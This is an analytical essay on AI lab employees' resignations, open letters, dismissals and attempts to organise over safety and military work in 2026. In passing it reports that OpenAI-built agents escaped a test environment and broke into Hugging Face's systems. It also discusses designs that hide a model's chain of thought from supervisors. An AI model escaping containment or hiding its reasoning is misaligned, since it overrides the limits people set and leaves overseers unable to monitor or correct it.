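In the most consequential departure, a group of OpenAI staff quit and founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that they cited concerns about how OpenAI was governed. There is little sign that losing them made OpenAI more cautious. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 it was competing with Anthropic for customers, researchers and investors. For the founders' exit to have improved safety overall, the benefits of Anthropic's own conduct and example would have to outweigh the effect of adding another company to the race.

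When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he gave reasons specific enough for the company to act on. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had disagreed with the leadership's priorities for some time. OpenAI closed the team that week and moved its work into other research groups, but Sutskever had also left, so it might have done this even if Leike had said nothing. Later that month, OpenAI set up a board committee on safety that included Altman, and Leike joined Anthropic.

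Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT and explained her decision in the New York Times. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and careers, producing what she called an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the company to break these promises because the advertising business would give it strong reasons to do so, Tech Brew (2026) reported. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News, and there is no report that it changed its plans because of her resignation.

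Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the company the same week. His letter to colleagues, also posted on X, warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not say which decisions he objected to, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted, so a chief executive who wanted to satisfy him would not have known what to change. He left to pursue poetry, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

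Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week, so half of the company's founding team had gone. Entrepreneur grouped them with the researchers raising alarms about safety. But Tech Brew describes their farewells as amicable, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that he had pushed them out. Counting every prominent departure as a protest makes the wave look larger than it was.

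### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Unlike Leike and Sharma, who had worked on safety, he had helped make the models more capable. According to Reporter.gr, he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at a wide range of work unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

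His thread on X accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but thought that no rival would behave as responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. In the Turkish version of the thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he calls this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from inside a private company. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sounded measured in the press but expressed fear in private.

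Coxon was more hopeful about coordination. He thought American labs could agree on a pace more easily after incidents like the one in July, when agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But he doubted the world was on course to avoid a global race, and thought avoiding one might take measures as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Anthropic could not have granted any of this by itself. Coxon accepted that his departure alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

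The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report. Alberto Romero, writing a day after the announcement in *The Singularity Paradox*, gives 140 million views and 700,000 likes, and says Coxon had never posted on X before. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so presumably fewer people saw the posts.

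Politicians noticed quickly, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, had arranged to meet one member of Congress and found about six asking him questions. Mowshowitz quotes this account from New York Magazine in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that voters' attention to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Mowshowitz thinks the Hugging Face attack had already started this shift and Coxon brought it to a tipping point.

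Two of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making sure that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

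Both men work on safety, so their opinions may not be typical of Anthropic's staff. But Hubinger's estimate was not unusual for the field. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control of AI. Hubinger and Marks also made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee, which they could not have done if they had left Anthropic.

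### What Anthropic did in the following weeks

Anthropic did not comment at first. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow down until they could credibly control how their models behaved. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the labs, setting common safety standards for the industry, and cooperating internationally, including with China. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

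Much of this reckoning had begun before Coxon left, though The Tribune's comment piece *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* attributes it to prominent resignations together with the uncontrolled behaviour of AI agents. By the time he left, the July statement Pacing the Frontier, whose title resembles that of Amodei's essay, had more than 1,300 signatures. Both companies had already paused some of their training while they investigated the incidents involving their agents, and Nolan attributes those pauses partly to the July statement. On the Sunday before Coxon's announcement, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

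Amodei's essay was long and detailed enough that he had probably begun it before Coxon left. The resignation may have led him to publish sooner, and it certainly gave him a larger audience. Anthropic also had other reasons to look responsible that month. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Tribune's piece suggests Amodei may have wanted to pre-empt government regulation. Without a record of what Anthropic's leaders discussed that week, nobody outside the company can tell how much Coxon's resignation influenced the essay.

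The company also may not have slowed down much. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic includes the weeks after the essay. In late 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander was still urging staff, in his Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, to make the labs honour their September commitments, for instance by setting a date for hiring the evaluators.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated. The bill would let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to one court in Washington and proved that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. But Amodei's second essay on pacing opposes broad federal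 preemption of state laws, so it is unclear how much of the draft Anthropic still supports.

More people resigned after Coxon. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said the companies were not being nearly careful enough. He wanted a change of culture as well as new laws. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls Coxon the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people voice opinions they had kept private once they see others doing it. This is plausible and fits the East German finding that a modest number of departures encouraged protest. But Robinson had his own reasons, mostly about everyday harms rather than extinction, and nobody knows how many of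 these people would have left anyway.

### Where leavers go

Public protests account for a small share of the movement between labs. The best-known estimates of the rest come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that keeps a database of people's careers and uses it to help recruit for the start-ups it invests in. In its 2025 report on technology hiring, the firm estimated that 80% of people hired by Anthropic at least two years earlier had stayed for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic.

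Databases of this kind rely largely on people's public career profiles, which may be out of date and do not show why someone moved. The figures would look much the same whether engineers wanted a more careful employer or faster-rising shares. OpenAI and DeepMind also had more engineers to lose than Anthropic did. Anthropic's short median tenure in People in AI's data came from rapid hiring, so it is consistent with the company's high retention.

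Researchers also moved in several directions in 2026. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she co-founded with Mira Murati and others, saying that being a co-founder was harming her health. She then reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors. According to Axios, she was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Several of Meta's expensive recruits also left soon after arriving, some for OpenAI. Romero mentions that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic, while Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, had gone from Anthropic to OpenAI. A risk specialist may reasonably choose the lab that seems less careful, because it may need them more.

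Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic, a more careful rival, before he left the industry. His move improved pretraining at the lab he trusted more, which also made that lab a faster competitor. He said nothing in public about OpenAI when he left, so its managers could learn no more from his departure than from any other. He criticised both companies only when he was leaving frontier work altogether and no longer needed either as an employer.

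Researchers who leave the industry do not help a rival lab, but they are the hardest to count. Romero says there are many people like Coxon and that journalists prefer stories about moves between labs. He names people inside the labs who share Coxon's worries but does not say how many have left.

### Whether the most worried leave first

OpenAI after November 2023 offers the best test of Hirschman's prediction that a careless lab loses its most worried staff first and then grows less cautious. Transformer counted eight people known for their AI safety concerns who had left by mid-May 2024. Four of them, Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, appear to have been among the roughly 3% of staff who did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return, though Leike had separately called on the board to resign.

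Transformer chose the eight because of their opinions, so the list cannot show that worried people left at a higher rate than others. OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed two of them, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. A better measure is the list of people OpenAI credited in December 2023 for its Superalignment research grants programme. Excluding administrative and communications staff, it had ten names. The sample is small, but seven of the ten had left by May, about five months later, whereas SignalFire's figures imply that about a third of OpenAI's recruits left within two years.

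It is harder to show that their absence made OpenAI less cautious. Leike complained that the company had neglected his team before he left, so the departures may have resulted from the change rather than caused it. Robinson's criticism in 2026 suggests that the problem continued or grew, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week he resigned. It accused them of leaking, an accusation that Alexander says now appears to have been false. But OpenAI had paused some training that summer, and its chief scientist was asking for binding rules. Based on Hirschman's argument, one would expect neither from a lab that had lost its critics.

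Anthropic fits a different part of the theory. Hubinger and Marks are about as worried as anyone who has resigned, but they have stayed. If Marks is right that concern increases with seniority, the most worried people at Anthropic also have the most influence, the most shares and the fewest better places to go. Coxon had come to believe that no lab was careful enough, so a comparison with rivals could no longer persuade him to stay.

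### Whether to quit or stay

Coxon urged other researchers to ask themselves whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. She had already told Shapira in an interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that nobody serious about safety could work at Anthropic.

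In the autumn of 2026 Alexander argued against this kind of advice in *Against SURA*, a post on LessWrong. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness", is his label for several ideas. On the SURA view, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if its rivals will not, and its worried employees should quit, whatever their job and however much better their company is than its competitors.

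In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's case before disputing it. Alexander would like governments to agree on a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks this probably will not happen. He therefore places much of humanity's chance of survival in what he calls Plan C, where there is no such pause. The most careful labs would then need a lead over the others, and staff who would use that lead to make their most powerful system safe. If everyone who worries about the risks has quit, the labs that reach that point will be run by people who worry less. Alexander also thinks that campaigning for unilateral stopping makes a global pause less likely.

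An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement over whether worried staff should resign. Suppose that humanity has a 95% chance of survival with a global pause. Without one, it has a 70% chance if worried staff remain at the labs and a 60% chance if they all leave. If the chance of a pause is 10%, the overall chance of survival with everyone staying is 72.5%. A mass resignation would have to raise the chance of a pause to about 36% to match this. If the staff make less difference, and their leaving lowers the chance of survival without a pause only to 68%, the resignation would have to raise the chance of a pause only to about 17%. The case for resigning is therefore stronger for people who think that safety work inside the labs achieves little, or that resignations move governments a good deal.

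Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a pause is unlikely and much of the hope lies in a world without one. He doubts that a few more resignations would do much harm in that world, and thinks they would make a pause more likely. He considers it obvious that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm works. He rejects the defence that someone else would do the job anyway, because it would excuse almost anything. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

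Alexander put the chance that a really good version of Plan C would work at over 90%. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it was wild to expect any company to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Much of the case for staying depends on the chance of success, because helping careful labs get a lead achieves little if they are likely to fail even with one.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that a plan for the responsible company to build dangerous AI first amounts in practice to racing. He prefers to judge conduct by what would happen if everyone adopted it, and staff at any lab can believe they are the responsible ones. Romero makes a similar point, describing xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as each founded to stop another lab from winning. This is a strong objection to joining a lab to help it get ahead.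 It has less force against a safety researcher who stays to test models or argue against releases, because that work does not depend on the lab winning.

Alexander's definition of SURA ignores what work a person does, and this omission is its easiest point to criticize. When O'Callahan left Google, his team lost someone who was making AI cheaper and faster, so his leaving served his aim even if nobody heard about it. A safety researcher's departure leaves the lab less able to notice danger, so it needs to bring publicity or a successful demand to make up for the loss. The case for quitting is therefore strongest for people who build capabilities, as Coxon did, and weakest for the only careful person on a safety team.

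In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that Alexander chose a weak version of the proposal to attack. Irving has in mind a lab that stops capabilities research on its own terms, moves the affected staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes if its rivals do not also pause. The careful lab would lose only part of its lead, and staff could ask for such a pause without resigning.

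Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wants more people to object inside the labs and some to quit in public. He thinks this kind of pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because companies fear that people who see them as the bad guys will be harder to hire and keep. Labs whose recruits care about safety probably do have this fear, but the resignations of Leike and Hitzig produced no visible concessions on their complaints.

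After the dispute over SURA, Alexander published advice for researchers. He wrote that those who stay should organise, and that those thinking of leaving should first take legal advice, because they may be able to threaten to quit unless they get a particular change. If they do leave, he wrote, they should make as much noise as Coxon did. He told them to hurry, since AI that improves itself could start to make researchers obsolete as early as the following year. None of the researchers who resigned in protest is known to have named a specific change and offered to stay if the lab made it.

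## Pressure from staff who stayed

Employees who stay can ask for a particular change and drop the matter once they get it, so executives have more reason to bargain with them than with people who have already left. Since 2018, staff at Google, OpenAI and other companies have pressed executives through open letters, questions at company meetings, political donations and, more recently, attempts to organise. They have seldom openly threatened to quit, so employers have had to guess how many might.

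### Military work

Most later campaigns resemble the 2018 protest against Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, the law professor Kate Andrias recounts that Google employees circulated an open letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and started an online group to discuss how to protest. About a dozen people resigned, which gave executives some evidence that the anger was real. Google let the contract lapse and published ethical principles for its use of AI, according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*.

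Andrias concludes that the campaign worked, and the result is hard to explain without it. But the contract was tiny beside Google's advertising business, so Google gave up little to end the dispute, and the publicity presumably embarrassed a company that depends on the goodwill of ordinary users. The concession also did not last. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge in its principles not to build AI for weapons, and a year later it was negotiating with the Pentagon again.

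In late February 2026 the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Trump administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government had until then used mostly against Chinese firms. During the dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep to the same two limits. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports that nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google supported it early on. 김 (2026), in *우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*, counts 957 supporters by 4 March.

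The signatories argued that officials were trying to divide the companies by convincing each that the other would give in, and that this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. The organisers checked that every signatory had a Google or OpenAI email address, so the letter showed staff at each company what staff at the other thought. It could not show them what the other company's executives would do, and it contained no threat to quit.

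Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, on terms that Anthropic had apparently rejected. Altman had told employees that the contract would contain the same safeguards Anthropic wanted. When critics warned that the military might use the technology to watch civilians, OpenAI wrote an explicit ban on domestic surveillance into its policy. Staff pressure and public criticism came in the same few days, so either could have caused the change. Clubic doubts that the limits would survive changes in the law, and points to rules that let American intelligence agencies collect citizens' communications through equipment abroad.

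At Google the campaign continued for two more months. More than 100 of its AI staff wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had publicly sympathised with Anthropic. In April employees sent another letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Its supporters included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Andrias puts the final number of supporters above 600. They wanted a complete refusal because harmful uses could take place on secret systems without employees' knowledge.

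Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pressed the case over lunch with Dean and in a direct message to the chief executive, and tried to make it harder internally for Google to sign. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and the company then quietly signed. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he quit because powerful people had failed to keep their promises about AI ethics under pressure.

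The contract allows the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Google's AI on classified work, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. He lists OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the companies with similar agreements. It is unclear how much of OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance still constrains the military under such terms.

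Google probably responded differently in 2026 because going ahead was worth more to it and fewer employees were likely to leave, both factors in the model of forty objectors. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, compared with about 600 who objected in April 2026. Refusing would have handed the work to half a dozen competitors and risked the treatment Anthropic had just received.

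In May, employees of Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, the first staff of a frontier AI company to do so. One of them told the Guardian that reports of the coming Pentagon deal had been a particular motive. The vote came too late to affect that deal, but it may give staff more influence over the next contract.

### Pacing the Frontier

The July 2026 statement Pacing the Frontier gathered more signatures than any of the military letters, but it is weak evidence that staff constrain their employers, because company leaders supported it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it with several of his co-founders, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies.

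The signatories also addressed their request to the American government and asked nothing of the labs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (blogging as thezvi) thinks the letter's modesty was deliberate and wise. People who disagreed about whether to slow down could all agree to prepare for it, and the word "pacing" avoided the associations of "pause" or "shutdown". Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" a danger that could kill everyone. Both are probably right. A milder demand attracts more signatures, but each one reveals less about what the signer would give up to have the demand met.

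Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask of how many people signed at each company by the evening of 28 July, measured against the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares understate support among researchers, because the employee totals include sales and office staff. Mowshowitz says that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed. Anthropic had the highest share, which fits Hirschman's prediction that the lab with the best reputation keeps the most worried staff. But signing was also easiest there, because the boss had signed and, a month earlier, the company had published research making much the same argument.

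In the days after Coxon's resignation, lab employees urged top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed, six people told the New York Times, whose report appeared in The Irish Times. Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. But two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared that arranging a slowdown among themselves would break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Altman therefore might not be able to deliver the slowdown he offered.

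### Greg Brockman's donations

OpenAI's staff had a clearer success over political money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and opposes those who want stricter regulation or limits on new data centres. It had announced that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Employees criticised the gifts as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made them in a personal capacity.

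According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, the super PAC told the New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. It did not arrive then or in the following quarter. In June OpenAI said in a blog post that no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become "for people here", and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". His message did not become public until 30 September, when the New York Times published it.

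Nobody is reported to have threatened to resign, but staff did say that people might leave. Lovely (2026) obtained internal Slack messages for the news site Semafor and reported on them in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. According to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic summary of his report, staff warned in the messages that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to rivals such as Anthropic. An employee who predicts that colleagues will leave takes much less risk than one who threatens to quit, and executives may still take the prediction seriously.

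Outsiders also claimed credit. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, responded that "the pressure is working", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes association with the group as having become almost poisonous politically. But some of its best evidence dates from after Brockman's June message. Politico published its account of the super PAC as the industry's "Death Star" in July, and about 100 Democratic campaign workers asked their party to refuse its money in September. These events cannot have caused Brockman's decision, though they may have discouraged him from changing his mind. The $200,000 that OpenAI employees pledged to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, in July also came too late to have caused it.

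The dates therefore favour the staff's account, but voters had already turned against data centres by June. Brockman had also let the first deadline pass months earlier, which suggests that he may have had doubts of his own. He told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

Giving way also saved Brockman $25 million, and few executives will be able to make a concession that costs them so little. It did little harm to Leading the Future, which had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In late October the group was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). There is no report that Brockman has resumed his support.

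Employees also told Curi that they had helped turn OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. If employees did help cause this shift, it would matter more than the lost donation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company's positions are driven by how fast its own technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies said that executives now expect some regulation and want to shape it.

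| Campaign | Demand | Threat to quit | What the company did | Other pressures | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Drop the drone contract | About a dozen resigned | Let the contract lapse and published AI principles | Bad publicity, small contract | No. Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 and took classified work in 2026 |
| We Will Not Be Divided, OpenAI, 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | None reported | Signed a contract, then banned domestic surveillance | Public criticism | Unclear |
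| Letter to Pichai, Google, 2026 | Refuse all classified work | None reported, though Turner later left | Signed the contract | Rivals' contracts, the punishment of Anthropic | Nothing to last |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Government help with tools for slowing AI | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Leaders already agreed, Hugging Face attack | Leaders went further in September |
| Brockman's donations, OpenAI, 2026 | Stop funding the super PAC | Warnings of losses to Anthropic | Brockman cancelled the second $25 million | Dislike of data centres, Brockman's own doubts | Yes, as of late October |

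### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the day after the New York Times reported Brockman's retreat, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all been pressing the company to be more careful. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to a letter the three wrote afterwards, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

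Balesni was campaigning to keep models' reasoning readable. Current models work through problems in a written chain of thought, which lets researchers see how a model reached a decision. Some newer designs do more of this work internally, which can make them more capable but harder to supervise. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would hide the chain of thought. He showed it to colleagues, a director and a senior executive. He also gave a copy without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

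On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers and others and asked to see their personal phones. They found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account.

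The researchers say the company gave them different reasons, none of them in writing. The company told Korbak that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. It told Balesni that he had talked too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. Wang says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three, along with Greenblatt, deny leaking anything.

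OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's email access in itself. It has not said publicly what any of the three disclosed.

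No independent body has published a finding. Alexander, who doubts the accusations, guessed in November that OpenAI was angry about the leak and had dismissed some people close to it to make a point. He gave no evidence, and he was recruiting for an employee organisation at the time. Wiblin thought it suspicious that the company gave three separate explanations in three simultaneous meetings. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason for saying so little, since saying exactly what was leaked could repeat the leak, but it could still have told the researchers privately. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed over an alleged leak in 2024, also disputed the accusation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

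An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which asked it to keep working with outside evaluators and keep models' reasoning readable. Later that month, OpenAI announced a pilot that had placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share. OpenAI endorsed the demands but did not keep the people who made them. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups.

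In Gehlbach's model, this amounts to raising *w*, how hard it is for employees to organise. The dismissals may have raised it a good deal, while the company lost only three people. None of the reports mentions colleagues threatening to leave unless OpenAI rehired the three. Nearly the whole staff had made that threat for Altman in November 2023.

Complaining internally may also make an employee easier to accuse. In his Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander warns that companies look for leakers among employees who had objected to what was leaked, and count how often each employee opened the leaked document. An employee who argues openly against a secret design will be among the first suspects, whether or not they leaked anything. OpenAI's staff also had reason to doubt that objecting achieved much. Some had warned executives about weak security and poor monitoring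 before the company's agents escaped, according to a New York Times report cited in Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*.

### Organising without a formal union

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It had begun as an informal project to help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked people deciding whether to leave to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

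In his November post, Alexander argued for going further. He argued that AI researchers can skip most of what makes union campaigns slow and bitter elsewhere, because a lab will want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, regardless of what the law requires. Organisers at a coffee chain need lawyers to protect them because the chain can replace them from a vast pool of applicants.

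In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", meaning two or more employees acting together over their working conditions. A company may not fire employees for joining such a group, talking to its other members, planning demands with them or striking over working conditions. It may, however, hire replacements during a strike and keep them afterward. Employees have these protections without an official union. If they win a majority in a secret ballot, they can also compel the company to bargain in good faith, but the law then gives their union less freedom to campaign on other subjects. Alexander does not expect AI staff to hold such a vote.

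The Act does not cover supervisors, which probably excludes some of the senior researchers with the most leverage. It also does not protect people from being fired for striking over something unrelated to their working conditions. A strike at Google over the Pentagon contract or at OpenAI over Brockman's donations would very probably be unprotected for this reason. Alexander thinks many safety demands would qualify, because whistleblower protection, outside audits and the size of safety teams all affect people's work. So does AI that automates AI research, since it would take the researchers' own jobs. He concedes that a demand based only on preventing the end of the world would not qualify, because a general disaster counts under labour law only if it harms working conditions more than it harms everything else.

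Alexander's claim that scarcity can substitute for legal protection holds in the model of the forty objectors under certain conditions. Suppose the objectors strike instead of quitting, and each striker costs the lab $1 million a week in delayed work and loses $50,000 a week in pay. Thirty-seven strikers could inflict $500 million of damage, the value of the early release, in about 13 and a half weeks. Each would lose about $675,000, about a third of the cost of quitting, and 37 of the forty would accept that loss. If the lab threatened to dismiss the strikers, they would face the full $2 million cost of leaving, and 32 would still hold out. Losing those 32 would cost the lab $640 million, more than the early release is worth, so it would do better to give way.

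If each departure costs the lab only $12 million, dismissing the 32 costs $384 million, and the lab is better off dismissing them. Legal protection would then matter a great deal, but the strike over an early release might not have it. Researchers can rely on their scarcity instead of the law only while they remain hard to replace, which is one reason Alexander tells employees to organise soon.

In May 2026, Meta employees began a petition against a programme that records their computer use, including mouse movements and keystrokes, to train AI models. More than 1,600 people had signed by mid-June (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*), which is more than signed Pacing the Frontier across all the labs. But the company laid off about a tenth of its workforce that month, so most of the signatories had little reason to think Meta would mind losing them.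 Instead of quitting, one worker in London changed their display name to "Union Rep" and began recruiting for a British union. Workers with so little leverage need legal protection far more than frontier researchers do. Andrias reports that only 1.3% of workers in the American professional and technical sector belong to a union.

Alexander's most ambitious idea is for staff at several labs to act together. He imagines Altman ordering researchers to build a looped transformer, a model that passes its work repeatedly through the same layers and so writes down less of its reasoning. If Altman said that Anthropic would otherwise build one first, OpenAI's organisers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike to prevent it. Two committed groups could hold both companies back without an agreement between executives, and antitrust law scrutinises bargaining by workers less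 closely than deals between competitors. Alexander admits that his example might be only borderline legal, particularly if the executives had quietly encouraged it. He would welcome the court case, since human-level AI might be developed before it ended.

### Objections

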